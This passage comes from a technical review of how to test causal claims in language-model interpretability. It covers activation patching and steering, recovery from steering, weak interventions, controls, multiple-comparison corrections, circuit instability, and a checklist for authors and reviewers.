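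The first result was less convincing than it looked. The interval from the larger test implies a standard error of about 40 tokens. With a quarter as many prompts, the standard error would be about 80 tokens, so a saving of 173 tokens is only slightly more than two standard errors from zero. Researchers who try several edits will occasionally get such a result even if none of the edits works.

Qi and Jiang suggest that the selected activations do different things at different points, so one that prolongs pointless repetition after one answer may support a useful check after another. They also found that the edit removed many tokens where the original reasoning had been long and added tokens elsewhere. The edit could work only on long reasoning, or this could be regression to the mean, since a run that happened to be unusually long will tend to be followed by a shorter one even without the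 edit. Comparing edited runs with repeated unedited runs on the same prompts would separate the two explanations.

The final method uses the intervention only as a measurement. After the model states an answer, the method briefly ablates the selected activations, records how much the stop margin rises compared with random ablations, and discards the edited computation. If the rise is large enough, the method returns the existing answer. Otherwise, the model continues from its original state. This saved 2.6 percent of reasoning tokens on 256 new prompts and did not turn any right answer into a wrong one. In separate multiple-choice tests, the size of the rise did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It reflects how ready the model is to stop, so the method still needs another way to check the answer.

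### Recovery during generation

A model can also undo an intervention through the text it generates. The steered model writes something off topic, that text becomes part of its input, and the model then corrects itself, even though the steering continues. This recovery happens across tokens, unlike the self-repair described earlier, in which later components compensate within a single forward pass.

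In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them toward unrelated ones by boosting a sparse autoencoder feature on every generated token. For each feature, they adjusted the strength until the model's first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B had to explain how to calculate a probability while they boosted a feature for body positions. The model began with standing, sitting and lying, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!", and then gave a mostly relevant explanation. The first attempt scored 0 and the second scored 75.

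Llama-3.3-70B restarted like this in 7.4 percent of 4,877 steered responses, and in 3.8 percent the last attempt was better than the first. In the four smaller models, from the Llama and Gemma families, fewer than 1 percent of responses included a successful restart. No model restarted in any of the 7,892 responses without steering. Since only one large model was tested, the difference could come from its size, its architecture or its training.

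Off-topic text in the context is enough to trigger a restart, so a restart during steering need not mean that the model detects the interference with its internal state. In a control experiment, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic beginnings to the same model without steering and let it continue. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 percent of cases, compared with 2 to 3 percent in matched steered runs. About 95 percent of the unsteered restarts succeeded, compared with about half of the steered ones. Continued steering therefore makes both the restart and its success less likely.

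The text also helps the model stay on topic afterwards, but does not seem to explain all of the recovery. In 447 cases, the researchers scored the relevance of what the model wrote under continued steering. The average score was 8.7 with no relevant text before it, 30.4 after a relevant passage written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. The unsteered passage therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the improvement. The model's own correction may simply be more helpful context than a passage of the same length, because it explicitly rejects the unrelated subject. Internal mechanisms may also contribute. When McKenzie and colleagues ablated 26 features associated with self-correction, restarts fell by a quarter, from 7.4 to 5.5 percent, while ablating random features did not reduce successful restarts.

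The result of testing a steering vector depends on which part of the text is scored. In the probability example, the steering works in the first sentences but appears to have mostly failed in the rest. Scoring each part of the answer separately would reveal the recovery. A vector that works with one system prompt may also be much less effective with another. Telling Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4 to 31.7 percent.

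Recovery of this kind probably explains only a small share of failed steering. Even in the model where it was most common, it occurred in fewer than 4 percent of steered responses, at strengths chosen to push the model off topic without making the text incoherent. But McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts. They tried using an automated judge to detect gradual returns to the subject, but it gave much higher scores than people did, so it is unknown how often models recover without an explicit restart.

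### When the intervention is too weak

Other studies have also decoded a property from the residual stream without being able to control it by steering. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after long reasoning. A linear probe could identify these errors with 71.6 percent accuracy, although always guessing the more common class would give 66.7 percent. Liu tried 29 ways of steering the model toward correct reasoning, and none reliably improved its accuracy on 1,273 questions.

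In this case steering did change the text, altering between 38 and 56 percent of the answers depending on the method, but it broke about as many right answers as it corrected wrong ones, or more. Liu attributes this to a heavy overlap between the direction for these errors and directions the model needs for the task. A small network trained to edit the state in a nonlinear way did better, correcting 140 answers and breaking 104, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. The failure was therefore partly due to using fixed linear vectors, and the information was at least slightly useful to a more flexible method.

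Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted an error into a model's written reasoning and let the model continue. Gemma-2-9B either ignored the error, corrected it explicitly or followed it to a wrong answer. Probes predicted the outcome better than simple guessing, but adding a single direction never reliably changed it in 11,556 steered continuations. Steering along eight directions at once, at the strongest setting, changed the outcome in 14 of the 57 cases (about 25 percent) in which the model had followed the error. This was the best result from many settings, so the true rate may be lower. Still, a researcher who had tried only one direction would have concluded that the behavior could not be steered. Even with eight directions, the cases in which the model ignored the error hardly changed.

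A null result is easier to interpret when the intervention is known to change something it should change. Liu used the same code to steer refusals, which did respond. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, had a much weaker check. They studied whether Gemma 3 4B bets differently after a final loss than after one it might still recover. A direction at layer 18 separated the two situations well on new prompts, but steering either way along it left the median bet unchanged.

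Walsh and Barkett also asked the model directly which kind of situation it was in. Steering toward "realized", meaning final, raised the share of that answer only from 14 to 20 percent. If the vector barely changes the model's judgment of the situation, its failure to change the bets is weak evidence about how the model chooses a bet. Many steered answers also broke the required format of exactly two numbers (about a third of the 648 responses at one setting), which makes small effects on the bets harder to detect.

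Han and colleagues handled a failed check more strictly. Before their state swaps, they had tried to steer the model along the gradient of a probe. They tested the method at the position where the model writes its final answer, where changing the outcome should have been easy. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. In particular, they do not treat it as evidence against *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), which decoded final answers before the model had written any reasoning and steered those answers along the probes' directions. In that study, the answer could be decoded almost perfectly in advance on two of four tasks, but much less accurately on logical deduction, where the models gained most from writing out their reasoning.

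Where an intervention is applied can matter as much as the method. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) succeeded in changing tool calls, which Sun and Kazakov's patches had not done. Its steering vectors were the differences between tools' mean activations at the last token of a few example requests per tool. In eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters, adding the vector switched the full tool name on 56 to 78 percent of new pairs. This intervention acts where the model is about to choose a tool, and its direction represents that choice. Sun and Kazakov instead changed a late-layer state after an earlier call, along with whatever it contained about the relation between calls. The studies used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of the site, but together they show that one intervention can fail to change a model's tool calls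 while another changes them readily.

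## What evidence a causal claim needs

A readout can change after an intervention for several reasons, and supporting a causal claim mostly means ruling out the uninteresting ones. The edit may have disrupted the model generally, or the reported site may have shown the largest effect of several hundred by chance. Stronger claims require ruling out more alternatives.

### The least that each claim requires

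| Claim | Minimum evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Causally sensitive | Replacing the state with itself changes nothing; the edit changes the readout on prompts that played no part in choosing the site | "The logit difference depends on the state at this site." |
| Sufficient to restore | Denoising between real prompts restores a stated share of the readout; a state from an unrelated prompt restores much less | "In this corrupted prompt, the clean state restores 60 percent of the logit difference." |
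| Necessary to maintain | Noising removes a stated share; a state from a prompt with the same answer removes much less | "Replacing this state removes 40 percent of the logit difference." |
| Mediating | Patches in both directions move the readout as predicted; donors that share the property have similar effects, whatever else is in their prompts | "The state carries information about the city, and the answer depends on it." |
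| Controlling free generation | In text written for new prompts, the behavior is much more common with the edit than without it or with a random vector of equal length; tests of other abilities also require written answers | "Adding the vector raised the rate from 10 to 70 percent of new texts and cost 3 points on mathematics." |

A claim that uses words like "encodes" or "represents" needs at least the evidence required for a claim of mediation. Negative claims need extra evidence. To claim that a site is unnecessary, an experimenter has to show that the edit could have worked, that no backup component compensated for it, and how small an effect the experiment could have detected.

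### Controls and what they exclude

The simplest control replaces an activation with itself. This must leave the output unchanged, so any difference indicates a bug. The other controls change the activation but leave out whatever the experimenter thinks causes the effect.

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, ran an unusually full set of tests. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct physics problems that contained an irrelevant number, such as the floor area of the laboratory in a question about kinetic energy. Each problem came in four versions that differed only in the irrelevant detail, so the right answer never changed. In half of the problems, the log-probability of the right answer was at least 0.5 lower in some version than in the first. They took 20 problems with large drops, knocked out four attention heads in layer 16, and measured how much of the drop disappeared,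 with a score of 1 meaning all of it.

| Edit | Explanation that a low score would exclude | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Knockout of the four heads | | 1.870 |
| Random change of equal norm at the same site | Any disturbance of this size has the effect | 0.021 |
| The same knockout at another layer | Any site would do | 0.374 |
| Activations from an unrelated problem | Any natural but foreign activation has the effect | −0.037 |
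| Activations from a problem with the same answer | The edit works by supplying the answer | 0.405 |
| Activations from a problem with an irrelevant number but no large drop | The effect has nothing to do with the drop in confidence | 0.590 |

The random change and the unrelated donor had almost no effect, so the size of the edit doesn't explain the result. The last two scores are harder to dismiss. Mishra and colleagues compare the 0.590 from the donor without a large drop with the 1.848 from one of the four heads alone, and attribute the remaining 68 percent to the model's sensitivity. But an edit that removed exactly the influence of the irrelevant number would score 1. A score of 1.87 means the model became more confident in the altered version than in the original, so the knockout did something else as well. Measured against 1, the donor without a large drop produces 59 percent of the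 effect. The researchers had also selected problems with large drops, and an edit that merely scrambles the model's confidence will tend to shrink an extreme value.

The other-site control also raises doubts about how narrow the mechanism is. The most important head was head 11 in layer 16, yet knocking out head 11 in layer 15, a different head that shares only its number, scored 0.540. The results support the claim that the layer 16 heads are necessary for the drop, but they don't show that the heads' function is to let irrelevant numbers in.

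If the claim is that a state carries the answer, replacing it with the state from another prompt with the same answer should leave the model's answer unchanged. For example, patching the state from a prompt about the Louvre into one asking which city the Eiffel Tower is in should still produce "Paris".

A positive control shows that an intervention can work by applying the same code, preferably at the same site and strength, to something that should respond. Han and colleagues drew no conclusion from their gradient edits because the edits failed this test. Sometimes the experimenter has to build the positive control. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) wanted to show that a model handles rare and common words with the same mechanism. Their tests could have missed a real difference, so they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending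 on a cue. Direct ablations confirmed that the rules relied on different components in six of these models, and the tests then detected the difference. The researchers also report that their main test had an 80 percent chance of detecting an accuracy difference of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the language model, so readers can tell which differences the null result excludes.

### A worked example: when models ask for help

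*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models that could either answer a multiple-choice question or consult an expert. A correct answer from either source earned one point, but a model that consulted the expert lost a stated number of points for waiting. At the highest penalty, 1.5 points, a correct expert answer left the model with a lower score than a wrong answer of its own. All seven models in the main experiment still consulted the expert, in 21 to 94 percent of cases. Several models did so more often with a small penalty than with none.

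The researchers used activation patching on three of the models to find states that carry this response to costs and to the wording of the prompt. The model replied with a digit, where 1 to 4 were answers and 5 meant asking. The readout was the log-probability of 5 minus that of the most likely answer, so the model asked whenever it was above zero. The experiment had these steps:

1. On 128 calibration questions, scan eight layers at three positions: the number that states the cost, the end of the rules, and the last token of the prompt.
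2. Fix one layer at the cost number and one at the last token.
3. On 512 questions from a different dataset, replace the state at each site with the state from the same question under another condition, such as with a cost instead of without one. Then patch in the opposite direction.
4. Subtract the effect of a random perturbation of equal norm, and check the code by replacing states with themselves.
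5. Repeat everything with new wording, costs and levels of expert accuracy.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a patch raises the readout by 0.6 and a random perturbation raises it by 0.1, so the adjusted effect is 0.5. If the state carries the response to the cost, the opposite patch should lower the readout, say by 0.3. A patch that only disturbs the model might push it toward asking whichever direction the patch runs, by 0.5 and 0.3. You et al. ranked the sites by half the difference between the two effects, which is 0.4 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. Requiring the effect to have the right sign in both directions excludes the second case.

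Three models, two sites, three kinds of change and two sets of conditions make 36 comparisons, each tested in both directions, for 72 tests in total. A comparison passed only if both effects had the signs seen in calibration, both confidence intervals excluded zero, and both tests remained significant after correction for all 72. Eighteen comparisons passed. The correction limits the chance of even one false pass to at most 5 percent, so noise can't explain this many. Introducing a cost had the predicted effects at both sites in Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. The effect of describing the cost as a wait appeared at the last token in all three models, but not at the cost number.

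These results support the claim that the chosen states influence the model's first-token preference for asking, in the direction expected from the change in the prompt. They do not establish control, because the readout is a single token. The criteria also set no minimum effect size, so with 512 questions a very small shift can pass. To claim that the state mediates the response to a cost, the researchers would have to report how much of the prompt's effect the patch reproduces, and show that patching in the state from a different question with the same cost has a similar effect.

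Patching at the cost number is more informative than patching at the last token, unless the chosen layer is so early that the patch amounts to changing the number in the prompt. The study kept the last-token site within the first 90 percent of the network's depth, but a state near that limit may already contain most of the decision.

The scan of Gemma-4-E4B also included a natural negative control. The last 18 of the model's 42 layers reuse keys and values from earlier layers, so nothing reads the states at earlier positions from layer 23 onward, and any effect of patching them would have to come from a bug.

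### Choosing the best of many sites

A sweep over layers, positions and heads can easily include 1,000 sites. In a simulated sweep where no site has any effect, the experimenter patches each site on 100 prompts. The score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.5, so the standard error of each site's average is 0.05. About 50 sites will pass a significance test at the 5 percent level, about half of them with apparently positive effects. The best site will appear to restore about 16 percent of the readout, with a p-value near 0.001, but its expected effect on new prompts is zero.

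False findings that arise by chance may look convincing in a real network, because residual stream states at neighboring layers are similar. A chance effect in layer 12 will often appear in layers 11 and 13 too, so the results look like a coherent band.

Selection also inflates the measured size of real effects. A site that truly restores 10 percent will pass this test about half the time, and its average score when it passes is 14 percent. A paper should therefore never report the score used to select a site as its effect size.

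The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 1,000 sites, each needs a p-value below 0.00005, which here means an apparent effect of at least 0.20. This removes nearly all false findings, but the site with a true effect of 0.10 now passes only about 2 percent of the time. Holm's method, which You and colleagues used, is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest of 72 p-values with 0.05/72, the next with 0.05/71, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits an exploratory map better than a claim about one site.

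Testing in two stages is usually more efficient. The initial sweep takes 100,000 patched runs. Retesting the 50 or so sites that pass it on 400 new prompts each adds about 20,000 runs, and the correction for multiple comparisons then has to cover only those sites. This procedure detects the true effect of 0.10 about 40 percent of the time. Testing all 1,000 sites on 400 prompts would detect it slightly more often but take more than three times as many runs.

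Mishra and colleagues acknowledge a similar selection problem elsewhere in their study. They used a probe to predict which physics problems would show a large drop, and the best of 28 layers scored 0.760, where 0.5 is chance. The interval of 0.675 to 0.838 doesn't account for picking the best layer. If all 28 layers were equally good and their scores were independent, picking the best would raise the score by about 0.08. The actual inflation is probably much smaller because neighboring layers give similar scores, but the probe beat a simpler predictor based on the model's output uncertainty by only 0.033.

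A test set also has to differ from the training set in the respect that matters. The researchers always tested the probe on problems outside its training set, but 71 percent of these shared a template cluster with a training problem. When they held out whole areas of physics instead, the score was almost as high, at 0.750, but they could not distinguish it from the scores of probes trained on shuffled labels (p = 0.37).

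### Intervals over prompts and seeds

A confidence interval should show how much the result would change with another sample of whatever the claim covers. If the claim covers a type of question, the experimenter resamples questions and keeps everything derived from one question together. You et al. did this by keeping each question's results under all conditions in the same resample. Treating four near-identical versions of a problem as four independent prompts would make the interval about half as wide as it should be.

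A plain patch on a fixed prompt involves no randomness, so another seed gives the same result. Seeds matter when an experimenter samples text or trains something, such as a probe or the rotation in distributed alignment search. The confidence interval should then reflect variation across both seeds and prompts. Extending the claim to other models requires testing those models.

Checking the results as data arrive, and stopping at the first significant one, also makes a false finding more likely. When there is no real effect, checking an ordinary 5 percent test ten times in this way raises the chance of a false finding from 5 percent to about 19 percent.

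### How far defensible choices change the result

Confidence intervals account for the sampling of prompts but not for the analyst's choices. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in 2024 that scores for how faithfully a circuit reproduces a model's behavior are very sensitive to seemingly insignificant details of the ablation, as Mahale (2026) recounts in *Explanation Multiplicity*. Such a score therefore partly measures the researcher's method. A circuit found by an automated search is a set of connections between components. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that the circuit's accuracy can rise by as much as 85 percentage points if the evaluation also keeps every other outgoing connection of those components.

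The circuits an algorithm finds can also vary with the prompts sampled. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, and it often exceeded the mean when effects were estimated from gradients. When the standard deviation is half the mean, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the average effect with a standard error of 5 percent of the mean. But when an algorithm ranks thousands of connections and applies a cutoff, small errors decide which of many connections with similar effects it keeps.

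One study measured how much circuits changed when the search for them was repeated under different conditions. It used the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. When the prompts were resampled, the average index across three models and three tasks was 0.56. For a task about comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, changing how the search averaged its scores and what it substituted for an activation gave an index of only 0.086. But these circuits were very small, with 10 to 33 connections for that task and 3 to 12 for indirect object identification. The indirect object identification circuits gave different answers from the full model on at least 69 percent of prompts, so part of the instability comes from searches that had not found a working circuit.

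Mahale examined what the variation would mean for people who have to rely on a circuit. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic, so the study tested whether two competent analysts would submit compatible statements. It combined options for seven kinds of methodological choice, all taken from published software, and applied them to indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used.

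Two randomly chosen combinations gave different statements 73 percent of the time. The most common statement, with 41 percent of the total, was that a widely distributed circuit in the early layers performs the task. The next, with 28 percent, was that a sparse circuit in the late layers does. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, reduced the disagreement only to 59 percent. Even among circuits of equal size, and with size left out of the statement, 27 percent of pairs disagreed about the layers. (For random circuits, the figure was 38 percent.)

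Bayat Makou and colleagues offer a partial reply by suggesting that different circuits may be samples of one mechanism. They extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence from five Pythia models, using rare words for some and common words for others. In the largest model, even pairs of circuits from the same type of words overlapped with an average Jaccard index of only 0.39. But when the connections found only with rare words were added to those shared by all conditions, they helped 81 to 97 percent as much on other types of words as on rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. The circuits still weren't fully interchangeable. In the largest model, those built from common words reached only 72 percent accuracy on rarer ones, which the researchers attribute to circuit size.

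Mahale tested this reply and found that the GPT-2 circuits did not behave alike. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of prompts, but chance would produce almost all of this overlap. For example, two unrelated circuits that are each right on 73 percent of prompts would both be right or both be wrong on 61 percent.

The two results may differ because the circuits differ in quality. A third of Mahale's circuits had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest ones chose the right name about half the time, so few analysts would defend them as explanations. Mahale's searches used gradient estimates, while Bayat Makou and colleagues used exact patches. When they tried a gradient method at the same circuit sizes in their larger models, it recovered 2 to 15 percent of the model's accuracy, compared with 79 to 99 percent for exact patching. Weak circuits cannot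 fully explain the difference, though, because Mahale's circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections still disagreed more than half the time. Each study used one family of models, so it is unclear which result is typical. Either way, researchers need more evidence than a single discovered circuit to call it *the* circuit for a task, and more than a difference between two circuits to claim two mechanisms.

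### Findings in random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis without correction for multiple comparisons found brain activity that tracked the emotions in the photographs. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with a BERT model whose weights are random, and finds many combinations of layer and direction that correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at the 5 percent level.

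Correcting for multiple testing removes those findings, but some such errors have other causes. At every layer of a trained BERT, probes predicted sentiment far better than chance, but not significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. The words alone carry much of the sentiment, and a random network preserves enough of this information for a probe to use. The paper's experiments concern probes, but Sutter and colleagues showed the same problem for interchange interventions with very flexible maps.

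The proposed test runs the whole analysis on B randomized networks. If k of them score at least as high as the trained model, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. Testing 1,000 sites separately with a Bonferroni correction would require about 20,000 networks. Comparing the trained model's best score across all sites with the best score from each randomized network requires far fewer networks.

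Comparison with a random network is most useful for methods that learn something, such as a probe or a rotation. It works poorly for ordinary activation patching because a random network can't do the task, so calculating the patching score would mean dividing by a near-zero gap between the clean and corrupted runs. For patching, shuffled labels or a partly trained version of the model make better comparisons.

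### Remedies and what they cost

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives a method for measuring uncertainty and stopping an experiment early. The experimenter first states which prompts and interventions the claim covers and chooses a score that ranges from 0 to 1. The method then produces a confidence interval for that score that stays valid however often the experimenter checks it, so the experimenter can safely stop as soon as the lower end passes a target.

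The more efficient version works like a bet against each possible average. To test whether the true average could be 0.90, it starts with one unit of capital and multiplies it by 1 + λ(score − 0.90) after every prompt, where λ is the size of the bet. If the true average is 0.90, the capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20, so reaching 20 excludes that value. With λ at its maximum of 0.5 and every score at 0.972, each prompt multiplies the capital by 1.036, so it reaches 20 after 85 prompts. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small with an average recovery of 0.972, the method needed 102 prompts because it starts with small bets. A simpler version that ignores how little the scores vary needed 1,875.

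Certifying a single claim therefore takes few prompts, but a precise interval doesn't make the score meaningful. The three name-mover heads alone passed the same target of 0.90 after 110 prompts, although Wang and colleagues' circuit contains 26 heads. A high score is weak evidence that the circuit is complete, as with any denoising patch at a late site. The scores are also capped at 1, which would hide an overshoot like the one in Mishra and colleagues' knockout.

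The result also depends on the stated interventions. In a compressed image classifier, Asiaee found 98 percent agreement with the original network when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but 56 percent when the chance was 50 percent. An experimenter can also sample likely failures more often and reweight the results, but in Asiaee's tests this was not clearly more efficient than ordinary sampling, and heavy oversampling made certification slower. In a scan of many components, the 5 percent error rate has to cover all of them together. With the simpler kind of interval and a number of prompts fixed in advance, covering 1,000 sites instead of one takes 2.9 times as many prompts per site.

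Méloux and colleagues suggest repeating the search for a circuit on at least 100 resamples of the prompts and calling the circuit stable if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative. It is strict for small circuits, because two circuits of six connections that differ in one have an index of 0.71. The computing time depends on the search method. Bayat Makou and colleagues needed about 736 GPU-hours for their 75 circuits, or roughly 10 each, so repeating the search 100 times for one such circuit would take about 1,000 GPU-hours. Gradient methods are much faster, but they cause some of the instability.

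Mahale proposes that anyone who relies on a circuit list the analysis choices a competent analyst could defend, run the analysis with all of them, and report the share of results that support the claim. This accounts for the analyst's choices directly, but it takes a lot of work, and the share depends on which choices are listed. Repeating the analysis with one alternative for each major choice takes less work.

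Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want the field to develop shared guidelines through continuous collaborative review. According to Mahale, they start from a case where two papers reached conflicting conclusions about one behavior, and a third found both partly correct but impossible to compare. Such review requires expert time more than compute. It could catch mismatches between a claim and its readout that confidence intervals don't show, but only if researchers release enough for someone else to repeat the work.

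### A checklist for authors and reviewers

| Authors | Reviewers |
|---|---|
| Write down the claim, the readout and the population of prompts before the sweep | Does the abstract use a stronger verb than the readout supports? |
| Choose sites, strengths and directions on one set of prompts, then freeze them | Did any test prompt, or another prompt from its template, help with the choice? |
| Count every site, metric and strength tried | Does the correction cover all of them or only the reported ones? |
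| Replace states with themselves, and patch a site that nothing later reads | Are both effects exactly zero? |
| Report random vectors of equal norm, other sites, unrelated donors and same-answer donors beside the main result | How does the main effect compare with the largest control, not the smallest? |
| Patch in both directions and give the share of the total effect | Do the signs reverse, and is the effect large enough to matter? |
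| For a null result, run a positive control and state the smallest detectable effect | Could this edit have changed anything at this site? |
| Resample whole groups of related prompts, and repeat anything trained with several seeds | What does the interval treat as independent? |
| Repeat the analysis with another corruption, another metric and, for circuits, another search method | Does the conclusion survive, or only the direction of the effect? |
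| Run learned searches on randomized networks, and compare edited states with natural ones | How high does the same search score where there is nothing to find? |
| For a claim of control, generate full texts and count the unfinished or damaged ones | Has a person read a sample from every condition? |
| Release prompts, code and the score for every prompt | Could a second analyst repeat the result and try other choices? |
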